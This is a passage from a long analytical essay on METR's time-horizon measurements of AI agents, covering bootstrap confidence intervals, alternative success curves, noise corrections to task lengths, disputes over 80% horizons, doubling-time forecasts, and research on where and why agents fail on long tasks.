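METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping, the resampling method that Hamilton used for his estimates of k. In his March 2026 analysis for METR, Barry describes resampling at three levels. For an agent with results on all of TH1.1, one resample works like this:

1. Draw 79 task families at random from the suite's 79, putting each one back after drawing it. On average, about 50 different families appear, some of them several times, and 29 don't appear at all.
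2. Within each family drawn, draw tasks in the same way.
3. For each task drawn, draw from the agent's runs in the same way.
4. Recalculate the family weights, fit the logistic curve and note the horizon.

METR repeats this many times for each agent, and the interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. Kwa estimates that reproducing METR's results takes about 300,000 logistic fits, mostly for these intervals.

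METR resamples task families, tasks and runs to estimate how much the horizon might change with a completely new set of tasks from the same pool. Resampling only the runs would give a much narrower interval, showing how much the horizon might change if the agent attempted the same tasks again. When METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

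METR has twice been able to compare its intervals with new results. In January 2026, it changed the software it uses to run agents and retested five agents on the TH1 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, and o3's fell from 94 to 78. All five new horizons were well inside the original intervals. As METR acknowledges, this was an easy test, because the intervals allow for new tasks and the tasks were the same.

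The change from TH1 to TH1.1 was a harder test of the intervals, although METR kept 155 of the 170 original tasks. Most horizons stayed within their old intervals. But the horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, just below its old lower limit of 4.0, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different pool, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them. A bootstrap cannot account for that difference, because it only resamples the tasks METR already has.

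### Wider intervals for stronger agents

The intervals have widened as agents have approached the end of the suite:

| Agent | Suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit divided by horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | TH1.1 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours | 1.8 |
| o3 | TH1.1 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | TH1.1 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20.4 hours | 4.2 |
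| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1.1 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | TH1.1 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | TH1.1 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 3.4 |

The two rows for Opus 4.5 show how much adding long tasks can reduce the uncertainty. When the number of tasks of 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31, the upper limit fell from 20 hours to 12. But about three weeks after releasing TH1.1, METR added Opus 4.6, whose upper limit is 5.5 times its horizon, a larger ratio than Opus 4.5 had on TH1.

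The upper limits grow faster than the lower ones because the data include too few long tasks. To rule out a 60-hour horizon, METR needs tasks of about that length that the agent often fails. TH1.1 has only five tasks of 16 hours or more and none over 30 hours. If a resample leaves out several of the long tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, few failures on long tasks remain to bring the fitted curve down, and it may not cross 50% until far beyond the length of the longest task in the suite.

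The upper limit of 66 hours is more than twice the length of the longest task, so it depends on the logistic curve as well as the resampling. Another curve could give a very different limit from the same resamples.

This uncertainty carries over to longer tasks. If we keep the slope of Opus 4.6's curve fixed and change only its horizon, the predicted success rate on a 160-hour task (four working weeks) ranges from about 12% at the low end of the interval to about 37% at the high end.

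On 8 May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. The interval for Mythos is narrower than the one for Opus 4.6, but this is little evidence of better measurement, since the suite has even fewer tasks near the horizon of a stronger agent. Mythos was the last agent METR added to this series, according to Nguyen and Fithian.

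The interval for Mythos lies entirely inside the one for Opus 4.6, but METR may still be able to tell which agent is stronger. Both agents attempted largely the same tasks, so if those tasks happen to be easy for AI models, both horizons will be too long. The ratio between the two horizons is therefore somewhat more certain than either horizon alone. Even so, Kwa sees little point in asking whether a new agent is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

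### Changing the curve

Barry estimated how much the choice of curve matters by refitting Opus 4.6's results with the alternative curves from his cross-validation test. Across the reasonable curves, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Other agents' horizons generally varied less.

For recent agents, most alternatives shorten the 50% horizon, by up to 35%, and many lengthen the 80% horizon, by up to 100%. Both changes occur because a few surprising failures on easy tasks make METR's standard curve too flat, so it crosses 80% too early and 50% too late. Barry notes that the results generally stay within METR's intervals. But because most of the alternatives shorten the 50% horizon, that of Opus 4.6 is more likely to be below 12 hours than above it.

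Barry's results imply that this horizon is 12 hours with the log-logistic curve and about 11 hours with the Weibull curve. Using a log-logistic curve with the same slope for every agent has a larger effect, lowering the horizon to about 8 hours and 20 minutes.

These small differences become larger on long tasks. For a 160-hour (four-week) task, the standard log-logistic curve gives Opus 4.6 a success rate of 18%, and the Weibull curve gives about 8%. The log-logistic curve with a shared slope also gives about 8%, because it has a shorter horizon and falls more steeply. For this agent, estimating the slope differently therefore changes the forecast about as much as switching to a Weibull curve.

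METR's intervals can also be too narrow for weaker agents. Nguyen and Fithian let the curve bend to follow the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. This substantially changed the estimates for six agents with 50% horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, moving some outside METR's original 95% intervals. The suite has plenty of tasks at these lengths, so the changes came from the shape of the curve rather than a shortage of data.

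### The penalty in METR's software

The mistaken penalty on steep curves in METR's software, which METR corrected on 3 March 2026, also affected the horizons. Instead of looking only for the horizon and slope that made the results most probable, the software maximised

10 × weighted log-likelihood − b²

where b is the slope and the second term is the penalty. Statisticians call this regularisation and often use it to keep estimates from following accidents in the data.

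The mistake made strong agents' 50% horizons too long and weak agents' too short. A strong agent passes most of the suite, so its results mainly determine the upper part of its curve. Flattening that part makes the curve cross 50% at a longer task length. A weak agent fails most of the suite, so flattening its curve has the opposite effect. The mistake also generally shortened 80% horizons.

Correcting the mistake lowered recent agents' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR's software still includes the penalty, but it now multiplies the log-likelihood by 100,000 instead of 10, so the penalty has no practical effect.

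The bootstrap could not have revealed this mistake, because METR fitted every resample with the same penalty. The correction was small compared with the intervals, but the mistake had shifted the estimates in a known direction, and wider intervals would not have fixed that.

### Leaving out the public tasks

METR keeps most of its tasks private so that AI companies cannot train on them. It has published 34 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 with their solutions: one of the very short SWAA tasks, 28 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks. Barry fitted the curve without these 34 tasks to check whether they raise agents' scores.

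Most agents' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, some up and some down. For Opus 4.6, though, the horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from four RE-Bench tasks on which it did far better than Opus 4.5:

| RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small chat model by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Solving programming contest problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
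| Experiments on how small models scale | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing a model's embedding | 50% | 100% |

Such a jump on public tasks could mean that the model had seen the solutions during training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks showed no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench ones. In RE-Bench tasks, an agent has to improve a measurable result as far as it can, and Opus 4.6 also does well on other tasks of this kind. Barry therefore thinks the scores are legitimate.

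If so, the full suite is still the better measure, and 7 hours is not a corrected value. But the result shows how much a few tasks can matter. The five RE-Bench tasks make up about a sixth of the tasks that take 8 hours or more. An agent that is unusually good at this kind of work will get a much longer horizon than one that is equally good at other long tasks.

### Correcting for noise in task lengths

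METR's standard fit treats every task length as exact. Barry had found errors in these lengths but could not remove them, because nobody knows the true lengths. He could, however, add more errors of the same kind and see how the horizons changed.

This is the idea behind SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Suppose that the recorded lengths contain one dose of noise. Adding a second dose shows how the horizon responds to noise, and following the same trend backwards gives an estimate of the horizon with no noise at all. Barry did this as follows:

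1. He chose how much noise to add, as a multiple λ of the noise already in the data, measured by its variance. At λ = 1, the data have twice their original noise.
2. For each λ, he made 200 copies of the data and multiplied each task length by a random factor. The factors varied most for lengths that METR had estimated, and less for lengths based on several baselines. He left the SWAA tasks unchanged.
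3. He fitted the success curve to every copy and divided the new horizon by the original one.
4. He fitted the formula e^(cλ) to these ratios, where c is a number that measures how strongly the horizon responds to noise.
5. He set λ to −1, which stands for removing the noise already present. The corrected horizon is then the original horizon multiplied by e^(−c).

With the standard logistic curve, the correction reduced Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. By the same formula, adding the same amount of noise again would raise the 12-hour horizon to almost 19 hours.

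Noise in the recorded task lengths raises the estimated horizons of the strongest agents because many of the tasks recorded as longest are really shorter, as the section on task lengths explained. An agent that passes a 6-hour task recorded as 24 hours gets credit for passing a 24-hour task. Before Opus 4.5, noise had little effect on 50% horizons because they were much shorter than the longest tasks in the suite.

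The bias goes the other way for 80% horizons. If METR records a 4-hour task as 1 hour, an agent may fail what looks like an easy task, and the curve drops below 80% too early. Recording a task as longer than it is distorts the curve less, because the agent was likely to pass the task anyway.

Barry also applied the correction to other curves. The values before correction in this table follow from his corrected values and the percentage changes he gives:

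| Curve for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon before | 50% horizon after | 50% horizon after, private tasks only | 80% horizon before | 80% horizon after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 5.3 hours | 70 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 5.2 hours | 77 minutes | 85 minutes |
| Logistic with a shared slope | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 5.6 hours | 96 minutes | 90 minutes |
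| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 5.2 hours | 68 minutes | 74 minutes |

After the correction, the four 50% horizons are much closer together, ranging from 6.8 to 7.9 hours instead of 8.4 to 12 hours. The shared-slope curve hardly changes, perhaps because noise in the long tasks cannot flatten just one agent's curve when all the agents share a slope.

Each of these changes by itself leaves the horizon within METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Leaving out the public tasks and also correcting for noise lowers the horizon to the bottom of that interval, or slightly below it with two of the four curves.

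The corrected values are still very uncertain. SIMEX extends a trend from noisier data to data with less noise than anyone has, using an assumed formula. The simulations also varied. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contain, the middle 95% of results ranged from no change to an increase of 150%. He concludes that noise may have lengthened the strongest agents' 50% horizons enough to justify reducing them by about 30%, but he cannot rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%.

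Barry also ran a cruder check without simulation, in which he changed every task length above 8 hours to exactly 8 hours and fitted the curve again. Recent agents' 50% horizons fell by 10 to 15%, and some stayed above 8 hours. Extreme overestimates of the longest tasks therefore cannot explain most of the length of these horizons. The check does not correct overestimates below 8 hours, such as a task recorded as 6 hours that takes 2.

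SIMEX also assumes that the errors are random and independent. If METR's contractors are all slower than the people a reader has in mind, the task lengths will all be too long for that reader, and adding random noise will not reveal this bias.

### The dispute over 80% horizons

The largest claimed error is in METR's 80% horizons, which Jonas Moss argued in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* are roughly ten times too long.

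Moss starts from the fact that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. "An 80% chance of success on one-hour tasks" can therefore refer either to a one-hour task of average difficulty for its length or to a one-hour task drawn at random.

An agent's success rate on a typical task can be far from its average success rate on tasks of that length. As a simplified example, suppose an agent's odds of success on a typical one-hour task are 4 to 1, or 80%. Suppose also that its odds are 20 times better on half of all one-hour tasks and 20 times worse on the other half. It then succeeds on 98.8% of the easier tasks and 16.7% of the harder ones, so its average success rate on one-hour tasks is only 58%.

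At an 80% success rate, the easier tasks cannot make up for the harder ones, because the rate can rise by at most 20 percentage points but can fall by up to 80. At 50%, the limits are equal, at 50 points each way. A 50% chance of success becomes 95.2% on the easier tasks and 4.8% on the harder ones, and the average is still 50%. The 50% horizon is therefore the same for random and typical tasks, but the 80% horizon is shorter for random tasks.

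In this example, the typical odds would have to be about 30 to 1 before the average reached 80%. If halving the task length doubles the odds, the tasks would have to be between seven and eight times shorter. Moss estimated a similar gap from METR's data:

| Agent | 80% horizon for typical tasks (Moss) | METR's 80% horizon | 80% horizon for random tasks (Moss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
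| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 110 minutes | 42 minutes | About 5 minutes |

Both sides agree that the horizon for random tasks is more useful. Someone who gives an agent a one-hour task rarely knows whether the task is harder than average. The two sides disagree about which horizon METR has been measuring. Moss originally thought that METR's value was for typical tasks and was therefore much too optimistic.

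Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to measuring random tasks. METR fits the curve to every run on every task, including the unusually hard and easy ones, and never estimates the average difficulty of tasks of a given length. If those unusual tasks make success less predictable, the fitted curve becomes flatter and its 80% horizon shorter. Barry agreed. An analyst has to average over the tasks separately only if the fit gives each task its own difficulty, as Moss's does.

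Moss accepted that METR's value is not the one for typical tasks. But he doubted that it is the one for random tasks either, because METR never explicitly averages over differences in difficulty.

Two later results support Kwa and Barry. One comes from LOESS, one of Barry's alternative fits, which estimates success at each length from results on tasks of similar length. LOESS makes no assumption about how difficulty varies, so it comes close to measuring success on random tasks directly, although it averages over a wide range of lengths. Barry's figures imply that the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 is about 67 minutes with LOESS, almost the same as the 70 minutes with the logistic curve.

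The other comes from Nguyen and Fithian, whose item-response fit includes the averaging step that Moss found missing. For the strongest agents, its success curves nearly match those from a logistic fit. If METR's approach overstated 80% horizons tenfold, the curves would differ widely.

Moss's horizons for random tasks are probably too short because his fit overestimates how much difficulty varies. He treated the recorded lengths as exact, so when METR recorded a length wrong, the error looks like a difference in difficulty. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar fit that also averaged over random tasks but handled tasks with estimated lengths separately. Its 80% horizons for the strongest agents were about twice as long as METR's.

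Moss also used the same spread of difficulty at every length, whereas Nguyen and Fithian let it vary. Moss noticed a cluster of very short tasks that were much easier than their lengths suggested. These tasks may have increased the estimated spread for longer tasks too.

A smaller disagreement remains over whether noise in the task lengths makes METR's value of 42 minutes for Opus 4.5 too short. Barry's best guess is that 80% horizons should be about 20% longer, but he could not rule out any increase from 0 to 50%.

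### Why doubling times are more certain

Errors in the horizons have much less effect on METR's estimate of how fast the horizons grow. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to allow for failed human attempts, tasks with few baselines and estimated task lengths. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves changed far more. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people's times would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3.

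Such an error doesn't change the doubling time, because the doubling time depends on the ratios between horizons. If every task really takes 2.3 times as long as METR recorded, every agent's horizon is also 2.3 times as long, and the ratios stay the same.

If all the horizons are too high or too low by the same factor, forecasts based on them give dates that are too early or too late. METR found that agents' horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, an error of a factor of 2.3 shifts a forecast by about five months, and the whole interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, corresponds to about 16 months of progress. Someone forecasting the year in which agents will reach a given 50% horizon can accept errors that would be serious for someone deciding whether to give an agent a particular project.

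The growth trend also does not depend on METR's choice of success curve. A reply to *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that many other curves fit the results reasonably well and still give exponentially growing horizons. Moss's item-response fit gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, almost exactly METR's 131 days, even though his 80% horizons for random tasks are much shorter.

The doubling time is less certain when the tasks change. For agents since 2023, it fell from 165 days on TH1 to 131 days on TH1.1, because the time-horizon estimates for GPT-4 went down and those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 went up. This drop of about 20% is twice as large as any change ErnestScribbler found. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but METR had to use the same TH1 estimates for the earliest models in both calculations.

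Errors that grow with task length could also distort the trend. If METR has overestimated the length of its long tasks but not of its short ones, recent agents' time horizons will be inflated more than earlier agents', and growth will look faster than it was. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, raised this concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025, since most of the longer tasks have no baselines. ErnestScribbler suspects that stronger contractors did the harder tasks, which would instead make growth look slower than it was.

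A constant doubling time is an assumption about how agents improve from one release to the next. Moss compared four growth paths: exponential growth in horizons, two forms of faster growth and one that levels off. All four fitted the TH1.1 results about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. A 50% horizon of one month arrived in September 2028 under exponential growth, in November 2027 under the fastest path and almost never under the one that levels off. Kwa expected the older results, back to GPT-2, to count against some of these paths, but Moss added METR's TH1 data and still found little difference in fit. Growth paths describe how horizons change from one agent to the next, so choosing between them is a separate question from the shape of a single agent's success curve.

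## Would the right curve show why agents fail?

Some researchers have read the shape of the success curve as a clue to how agents fail. Ord originally took the exponential fit as a hint that agents rarely recover from a failed step. Hamilton concluded from his low values of k that agents become less likely to fail the further they get, rather than accumulating errors and getting worse. He suggested that developers train agents to reduce their hazard over the course of a task, as people seem to do.

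These explanations have different practical consequences. If most fatal mistakes come early, an operator should check the agent's first decisions. If the hazard is constant, checks are equally useful throughout. If the hazard rises as the task goes on, breaking up the work may help. But a success curve combines results from many different tasks, so even a perfectly measured curve could not show which explanation is right.

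### How constant hazards can look like a falling one

As Ord noted, mixing easy and hard tasks can make the hazard appear to fall even if it is constant within every task.

Suppose that half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour. Each extra hour of task length reduces the agent's success rate by a relative 4% on easy tasks and 50% on hard ones, however long the tasks already are.

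| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Overall success | Share of successes lost if tasks were an hour longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 50% | 73% | 20% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% | 7% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 0.002% | 25% | 4% |

About a third of the agent's successes at 1 hour are on hard tasks, but nearly all of its successes at 16 hours are on easy ones. The overall hazard falls because hard tasks make up less and less of the successes, even though the hazard never falls on any particular task. A Weibull curve through the overall success rates at 1 and 4 hours has a k of 0.66, close to the typical fitted value for real agents, while the true k for each kind of task is 1.

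With a continuous range of difficulty, the result can be exactly a log-logistic curve. Let λ be a task's hazard rate, which is constant within the task, so that the agent's chance of success at length t is e^(−λt). Suppose that λ varies across tasks according to an exponential distribution with rate c. Low hazards are then the most common, and the average hazard is 1/c. To get the overall success rate, we multiply the share of tasks with each hazard by the chance of success on them, and add up the results:

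S(t) = ∫₀^∞ c e^(−cλ) × e^(−λt) dλ = c / (c + t) = 1 / (1 + t/c)

This is METR's log-logistic curve with a slope b of 1 and a 50% horizon of c. Its hazard rate is 1/(c + t). If c is 4 hours, the hazard falls from 25% per hour on the shortest tasks to 12.5% at 4 hours and 2.3% at 40 hours, even though the hazard stays constant within each task.

Zhao shows that other distributions of difficulty can produce any log-logistic curve with b up to 1 and any Weibull curve with k up to 1. METR's average b of 0.87 is within this range. A mixture of constant hazards cannot produce a log-logistic curve with b above 1, because that curve's hazard rises at first and the mixture's hazard never rises.

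The hazard within each task need not be constant either. Zhao calculates that a log-logistic curve with a b of 0.8 could come from tasks on which the hazard falls slightly, stays the same, or doubles with every doubling of length. The more the hazard rises within tasks, the more the tasks must differ in difficulty to produce the same overall curve.

The derivation also shows that a heavy tail may depend on long tasks that are unusually easy per hour of work. With a c of 4 hours, the curve predicts that the agent succeeds on 2.4% of 160-hour tasks. The average hazard on the tasks it completes is about 0.6% per hour, roughly 40 times lower than the average for all tasks. If few month-long projects are that easy, the true success rate will be lower than the curve predicts, however well the curve fits shorter tasks.

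### How much do tasks of the same length differ?

In six runs per task, GPT-5 always passed about a third of METR's tasks near its 50% horizon and always failed another third, which suggests that the differences between these tasks are large. If it had an even chance on every task, it would get six identical results on only about 3% of them.

Other results support this, including the share of identical results that Nguyen and Fithian found across 26 models and the wide spread of difficulty in Moss's fit. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent eight runs on each of 150 real software problems. It solved 77 every time and never solved 28. Its overall success rate was 68%, so if the problems had been equally hard, we would expect it to solve about 7 every time and to solve every problem at least once. The problems vary in length,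 which explains some of the difference.

Tasks therefore differ enough to make the overall hazard fall noticeably, regardless of how it changes within each task. The hazard may also fall within tasks.

### Comparing pairs of runs

Repeated runs can help separate the two effects. If a task of length t has a constant hazard λ, two independent runs both succeed with probability e^(−2λt). This is also the chance that a single run succeeds on a task twice as long with the same hazard. The equality still holds after averaging over easy and hard tasks, as long as the mix of difficulty is the same at every length.

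Zhao turned this into a test by comparing, for each agent, how often two runs on the same task both succeeded with how often single runs succeeded on longer tasks. If hazards are constant within tasks, the two rates match when the longer tasks are twice as long. If hazards fall within tasks, the rates match at more than twice the length, and if hazards rise, they match at less than twice.

Roughly, two GPT-5 runs on the same task both succeed on the third of tasks it always passes and on perhaps a quarter of the mixed third, or about 40% of tasks overall. Its fitted curve gives a success rate of only about 32% on tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, so its paired runs succeed too often for constant hazards. Zhao's estimate from all of GPT-5's results on TH1 implies a matching length of only about 1.2 times the original, with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 1.4.

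Zhao found no agent for which the test showed a falling hazard within tasks. The test pointed to a rising hazard for the five strongest agents on TH1 and for nine of the ten strongest on TH1.1.

The evidence for rising hazards is fragile. When Zhao used only the TH1.1 tasks whose lengths came from timing people, the test was inconclusive for all ten agents. Runs may also resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, such as METR launching them together on the same infrastructure. This would make joint successes more common, which would look like a rising hazard. Zhao therefore repeated the test with pairs of runs from different batches. All five agents on TH1 still showed a rising hazard, but on TH1.1 only three of the five agents he could test did.

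METR's data also do not include the same task at different lengths, so Zhao has to assume that a 2-hour task behaves like the first 2 hours of a longer one. Without that assumption, the result could simply mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than the time people need for them grows. The test is better evidence against Hamilton's explanation than for any particular alternative.

### Why the human curve is flatter

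Hamilton also fitted a Weibull curve to the results of METR's human contractors and got a k of about 0.37, compared with about 0.6 for a typical agent. Ord thinks this gap is important because a person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks.

Ord had already noticed in 2025 that the human success rate falls slowly. People succeeded on about half of the tasks of 1.5 hours. With a constant hazard, they would succeed on 25% at 3 hours, 6% at 6 hours and 0.4% at 12 hours, but their actual success rate at 12 hours was above 20%. (Ord's essay gives 12.5% and 6.25% for the last two lengths, because it halves the rate at each doubling instead of squaring it. The gap is therefore larger than he thought.)

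Ord suggested that people may be better than agents at correcting their mistakes, but he also pointed out that the human curve combines results from people of different ability. The example with easy and hard tasks also applies to two people, one with a half-life of 16 hours and the other with a half-life of 1 hour. The stronger person would account for nearly all the successes on the longest tasks, so the combined curve would flatten even if neither person ever recovered from a mistake.

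An agent's curve combines results from different tasks, but the human curve also combines results from different people. So we would expect a lower k for people even if each person failed in the same way as an agent. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger contractors, as ErnestScribbler suspects, that would flatten the human curve further. A fairer comparison would fit a separate curve to each contractor's results, or a single curve to the combined results of several agents of different strength.

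### Finding the point of failure

Studies of what happens within individual runs show that the simplest version of Ord's chain, in which any failed step fails the whole task, is wrong for many runs. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs by seven models on tasks done by typing commands into a terminal. Of the successful runs, 71% included at least one error from which the agent recovered. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), which covers agents that search for information and write up the answer, the figure was 37%. The chain could still be a fair description if a step counts as failed only when the agent makes an error and doesn't repair it.

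In the terminal study, the error that decided the outcome usually came early. The median failed run had 27 steps, and the median decisive error was at step 7. The first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16.

This seems to support a hazard that falls as a task goes on. With about 34% of all runs succeeding, we would expect half of the fatal errors to come in the first 37% of the work if every task had the same constant hazard. The study found that half came earlier than that.

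But differences between tasks can distort this comparison too. On a task that an agent almost never completes, a fatal error usually comes early even if the hazard is constant. For the hard 4-hour tasks in the earlier example, half of the fatal errors come in the first 23% of the work. Agents also tend to keep going after a fatal error, as they did in 82% of the failed runs. The extra steps make the error look earlier as a share of the run.

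The decisive error is also hard to identify from a record of the run. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs, and it placed the original fault at a median of 18% of the way through. In 37 of the 88 runs that also had human labels, the model placed the fault earlier than the step people had marked as decisive.

Shen and colleagues measured the point of failure directly. They took 47 failed runs, restored the agent's working environment to its state at various steps, and let the agent continue from each step many times. The share of continuations that succeeded shows the agent's remaining chance of success at that step. They ran 15,576 continuations, or about 331 for each failed run.

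The largest drop in the chance of success came at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first change to the code, often when the agent adopted a wrong diagnosis. Shen and colleagues chose problems on which the agent had mixed results, so very hard problems cannot explain the early drop. This is some evidence that the hazard falls within tasks, and it conflicts with Zhao's test. But it comes from one main agent and a small set of problems, and failed runs may again have been longer than the work required.

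In 30 of the 47 runs, the agent's chances declined over several steps, with no single step accounting for half of the loss. This does not fit well with the idea of a hazard, where a run is intact until one moment and has failed after it.

Shen and colleagues also asked four AI judges to mark the first mistake in each failed run. Only 7 of their 188 answers named the step where the agent's chance of success fell most. The researchers tested some of the marked steps, and at about two thirds of those the chance of success did not fall at all. Studies that rely on annotation may therefore be wrong about when runs fail, even if their annotators agree.

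### Tasks with a chosen number of steps

Another way to avoid mixing easy and hard tasks is to make one task longer without changing anything else. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) did this with a simple addition task. The researchers gave a language model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each common five-letter word in it. On each turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. It did not have to plan or know anything beyond the dictionary, and the researchers could choose the number of turns.

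All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If a model's accuracy stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would not fall below 50% until turn 69. Sinha and colleagues found that per-turn accuracy declined as the task went on, so the hazard was rising.

To find out why, they rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy was lower than on the first turn even when all the earlier answers were correct, which suggests the growing length of the text was part of the problem. It fell further as the share of wrong answers increased, so seeing their own mistakes made the models more likely to make new ones.

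Very large models mostly overcame the first problem but not the second. Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer were not affected by earlier mistakes. Reasoning also let models do many more additions in a single turn. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

Success also falls faster than exponentially on other repetitive tasks. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, without tools, on replacing letters, adding long numbers and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. It rejected a constant error rate for all 19 combinations of model and task it analysed. A Weibull curve with k above 1 scored best for 14 of them, but the data could not clearly distinguish it from other curves that fall faster than an exponential.

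Hou and colleagues then split the multiplication task into parts and gave the model each part separately. The length at which Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded half the time rose from about 80 symbols to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. Splitting the task would have made no difference if every symbol carried the same risk of error, so doing the whole task in one run made errors more likely here.

A rising hazard may come from only one part of the work. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a model had to recognise repeated records, process the current one and keep a count. As the number of steps grew, the model made more errors in recognising repeats, but it processed records about as accurately as before and never lost count. When irrelevant text was inserted before each step, however, it lost count in every trial.

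These results are compatible with METR's flatter curves, because the hazard can fall across a varied set of tasks even if it rises within each one. But the results do not show that the hazard rises within each task in METR's suite. An agent writing software can run its program, see an error message and fix the bug, whereas the models in these exercises had no feedback of this kind. Replacing letters in a long string is also easy to divide into independent pieces, so METR would not count it as a long task.

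A more realistic experiment would set goals at several points in one connected project. Zhao proposes running an agent repeatedly on such nested versions of the same task and inserting errors to see whether it recovers. With a 16-hour project, for example, researchers could compare success at 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours without changing the kind of work. They could see whether the agent's hazard rises or falls within that project, and how much of the change depends on its ability to repair mistakes.

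## How can evidence on longer tasks be gathered?

Testing an agent on several stages of one long project still requires designing the project, scoring it and finding out how long people need for each stage. METR has tried to do this work by writing longer tasks. Other researchers avoid part of it by having agents rebuild existing software, estimating task lengths without timing anyone, or recording how agents do in real work. These methods can supply many more results, but they leave more doubt about how long the tasks are and why people gave them to agents.

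### METR's longer suite

Kinniment and colleagues introduced TH2 on 20 November 2026 in an assessment of how well public models do work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimates take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones.

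Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. In METR's usual sense, this means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, more than three times that of Claude Opus 4.6. Faisal also reports that the length of tasks the leading agents can complete now doubles about every 3.6 months.

METR's earlier estimate of the doubling time was 131 days, or 4.3 months. Horizons grow about sevenfold a year at that rate and tenfold at the new one. The faster rate doesn't necessarily mean that progress has sped up, because the doubling time fell by slightly more, about 20%, when METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1. The two rates also give similar near-term forecasts. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would reach 40 hours in August at the new rate and in September at the old one.

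Most of the human times in TH2 are estimates, compared with 29% in TH1.1, so the bias that Barry found in TH1.1 could also affect TH2. He suggested reducing the horizons of the strongest agents on TH1.1 by 30%. The same reduction would turn a horizon of 40 hours into 28. The right correction for TH2 could be smaller if the suite has plenty of tasks well beyond the agents' horizons, because the bias is worst when an agent passes most of the longest tasks.

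In March, Cotra predicted that her colleagues at METR might struggle to create enough tasks of the same kind to measure agents' true horizons through the end of the year. She was at least partly right, because although METR produced much longer tasks, it mostly did not time people on them.

Kinniment and colleagues also included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, agents designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use. METR's staff rated the designs and found none good enough. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. In another task, agents scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

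Such tasks are hard to place on a success curve, which requires a pass or fail for every run and a length for every task, because here both depend on someone's opinion. Matt Putz, one of Kinniment's co-authors, told MIT Technology Review that tasks of this kind are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". METR also has only a few of them, so it is hard to predict how quickly agents will improve. METR says that capabilities are getting harder to measure, partly because a program can't score much of the work that agents still do badly.

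### What TH2 can show about the curves

All three curves can have a 50% horizon of 40 hours that doubles every 3.6 months, so neither figure is evidence for one curve over the others.

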